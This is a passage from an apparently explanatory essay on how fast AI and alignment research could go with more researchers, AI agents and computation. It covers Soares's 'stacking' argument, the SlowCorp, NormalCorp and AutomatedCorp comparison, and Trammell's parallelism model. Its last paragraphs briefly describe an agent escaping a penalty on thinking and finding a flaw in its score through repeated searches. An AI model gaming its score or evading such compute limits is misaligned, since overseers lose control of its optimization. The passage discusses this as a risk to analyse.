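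In 2023 he added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team doesn't cut the time to about a quarter. Talented newcomers tend to start in new directions, and assistants might double a leading researcher's speed. If every direction needs 30 years of work, starting more of them doesn't bring the solution any closer.

One reader replied that this depends on treating the 30 years as fixed. If 30 years is only an average, and each direction's chance of success is the same every year, then the first success among ten independent directions comes after three years on average, as if ten people had shared the work perfectly. Another reader noted that Soares's point still holds if each direction has a minimum time. If success takes 20 years plus a random wait that averages ten, one researcher needs 30 years on average and ten need 21, but even a million need 20.

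Other replies questioned whether the problem itself prevents researchers' work from stacking. Failed attempts can show later researchers where not to look. Academic journals push authors to build on published work, while online alignment forums often reward people for inventing their own frameworks. Engineering also seems easier to divide among people than theory, judging by how quickly technology advances in wartime. So Soares may be right about work that requires new concepts but overestimate how much of alignment research requires them.

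*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* applies similar reasoning to AI research and development (R&D). It compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computation, measured in years of use of the H100, a common AI chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
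| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one year. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. The essay then argues that anyone who agrees should expect a similar speedup, at least tenfold, from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

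If that guess is right, a fixed total of computation leaves a lot of room for faster progress. But the companies also differ in the number and quality of their staff, so the comparison doesn't isolate serial time. The essay allows for this by assuming that extra staff bring sharply diminishing returns. Under its assumptions, going from 800 people to 4,000 and from 4,000 to 200,000 are each worth only about a threefold increase in speed.

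In Trammell's general model, research progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of using a lot of it at once. Those means include simulators, ways of coordinating teams of AI agents, and anything else that lets people or programs work in parallel without duplicating effort. AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the old ones know. But copies share biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

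In this model, there is a limit to how many researchers can be useful at any given time, but research can raise that limit. Nobody has measured how quickly it does so. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents start to duplicate work.

### Firm limits and lower odds

A cap on total computation can set a firm upper limit on how much optimization a search adds if two conditions hold. The budget must count all computation, wherever it happens, and the search's result must be compared with what the agent would have done without searching, so that stored knowledge doesn't count. The limits given above for independent draws and for yes-or-no answers then roughly hold on average.

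A cap on serial depth doesn't set a comparable limit unless something also caps the number of processors. A depth cap can still make some tasks infeasible, such as a long series of repeated squarings, if no shortcut exists and the agent can't get the steps done elsewhere.

Outside those conditions, either cap only makes strong optimization less likely. The risk accumulates over repeated decisions, as it does for an agent that might escape Kinniment's penalty on thinking. An agent that examines 1,000 plans in each of 1,000 decisions is as likely to find a one-in-a-million flaw in its score as one that examines a million plans at once.
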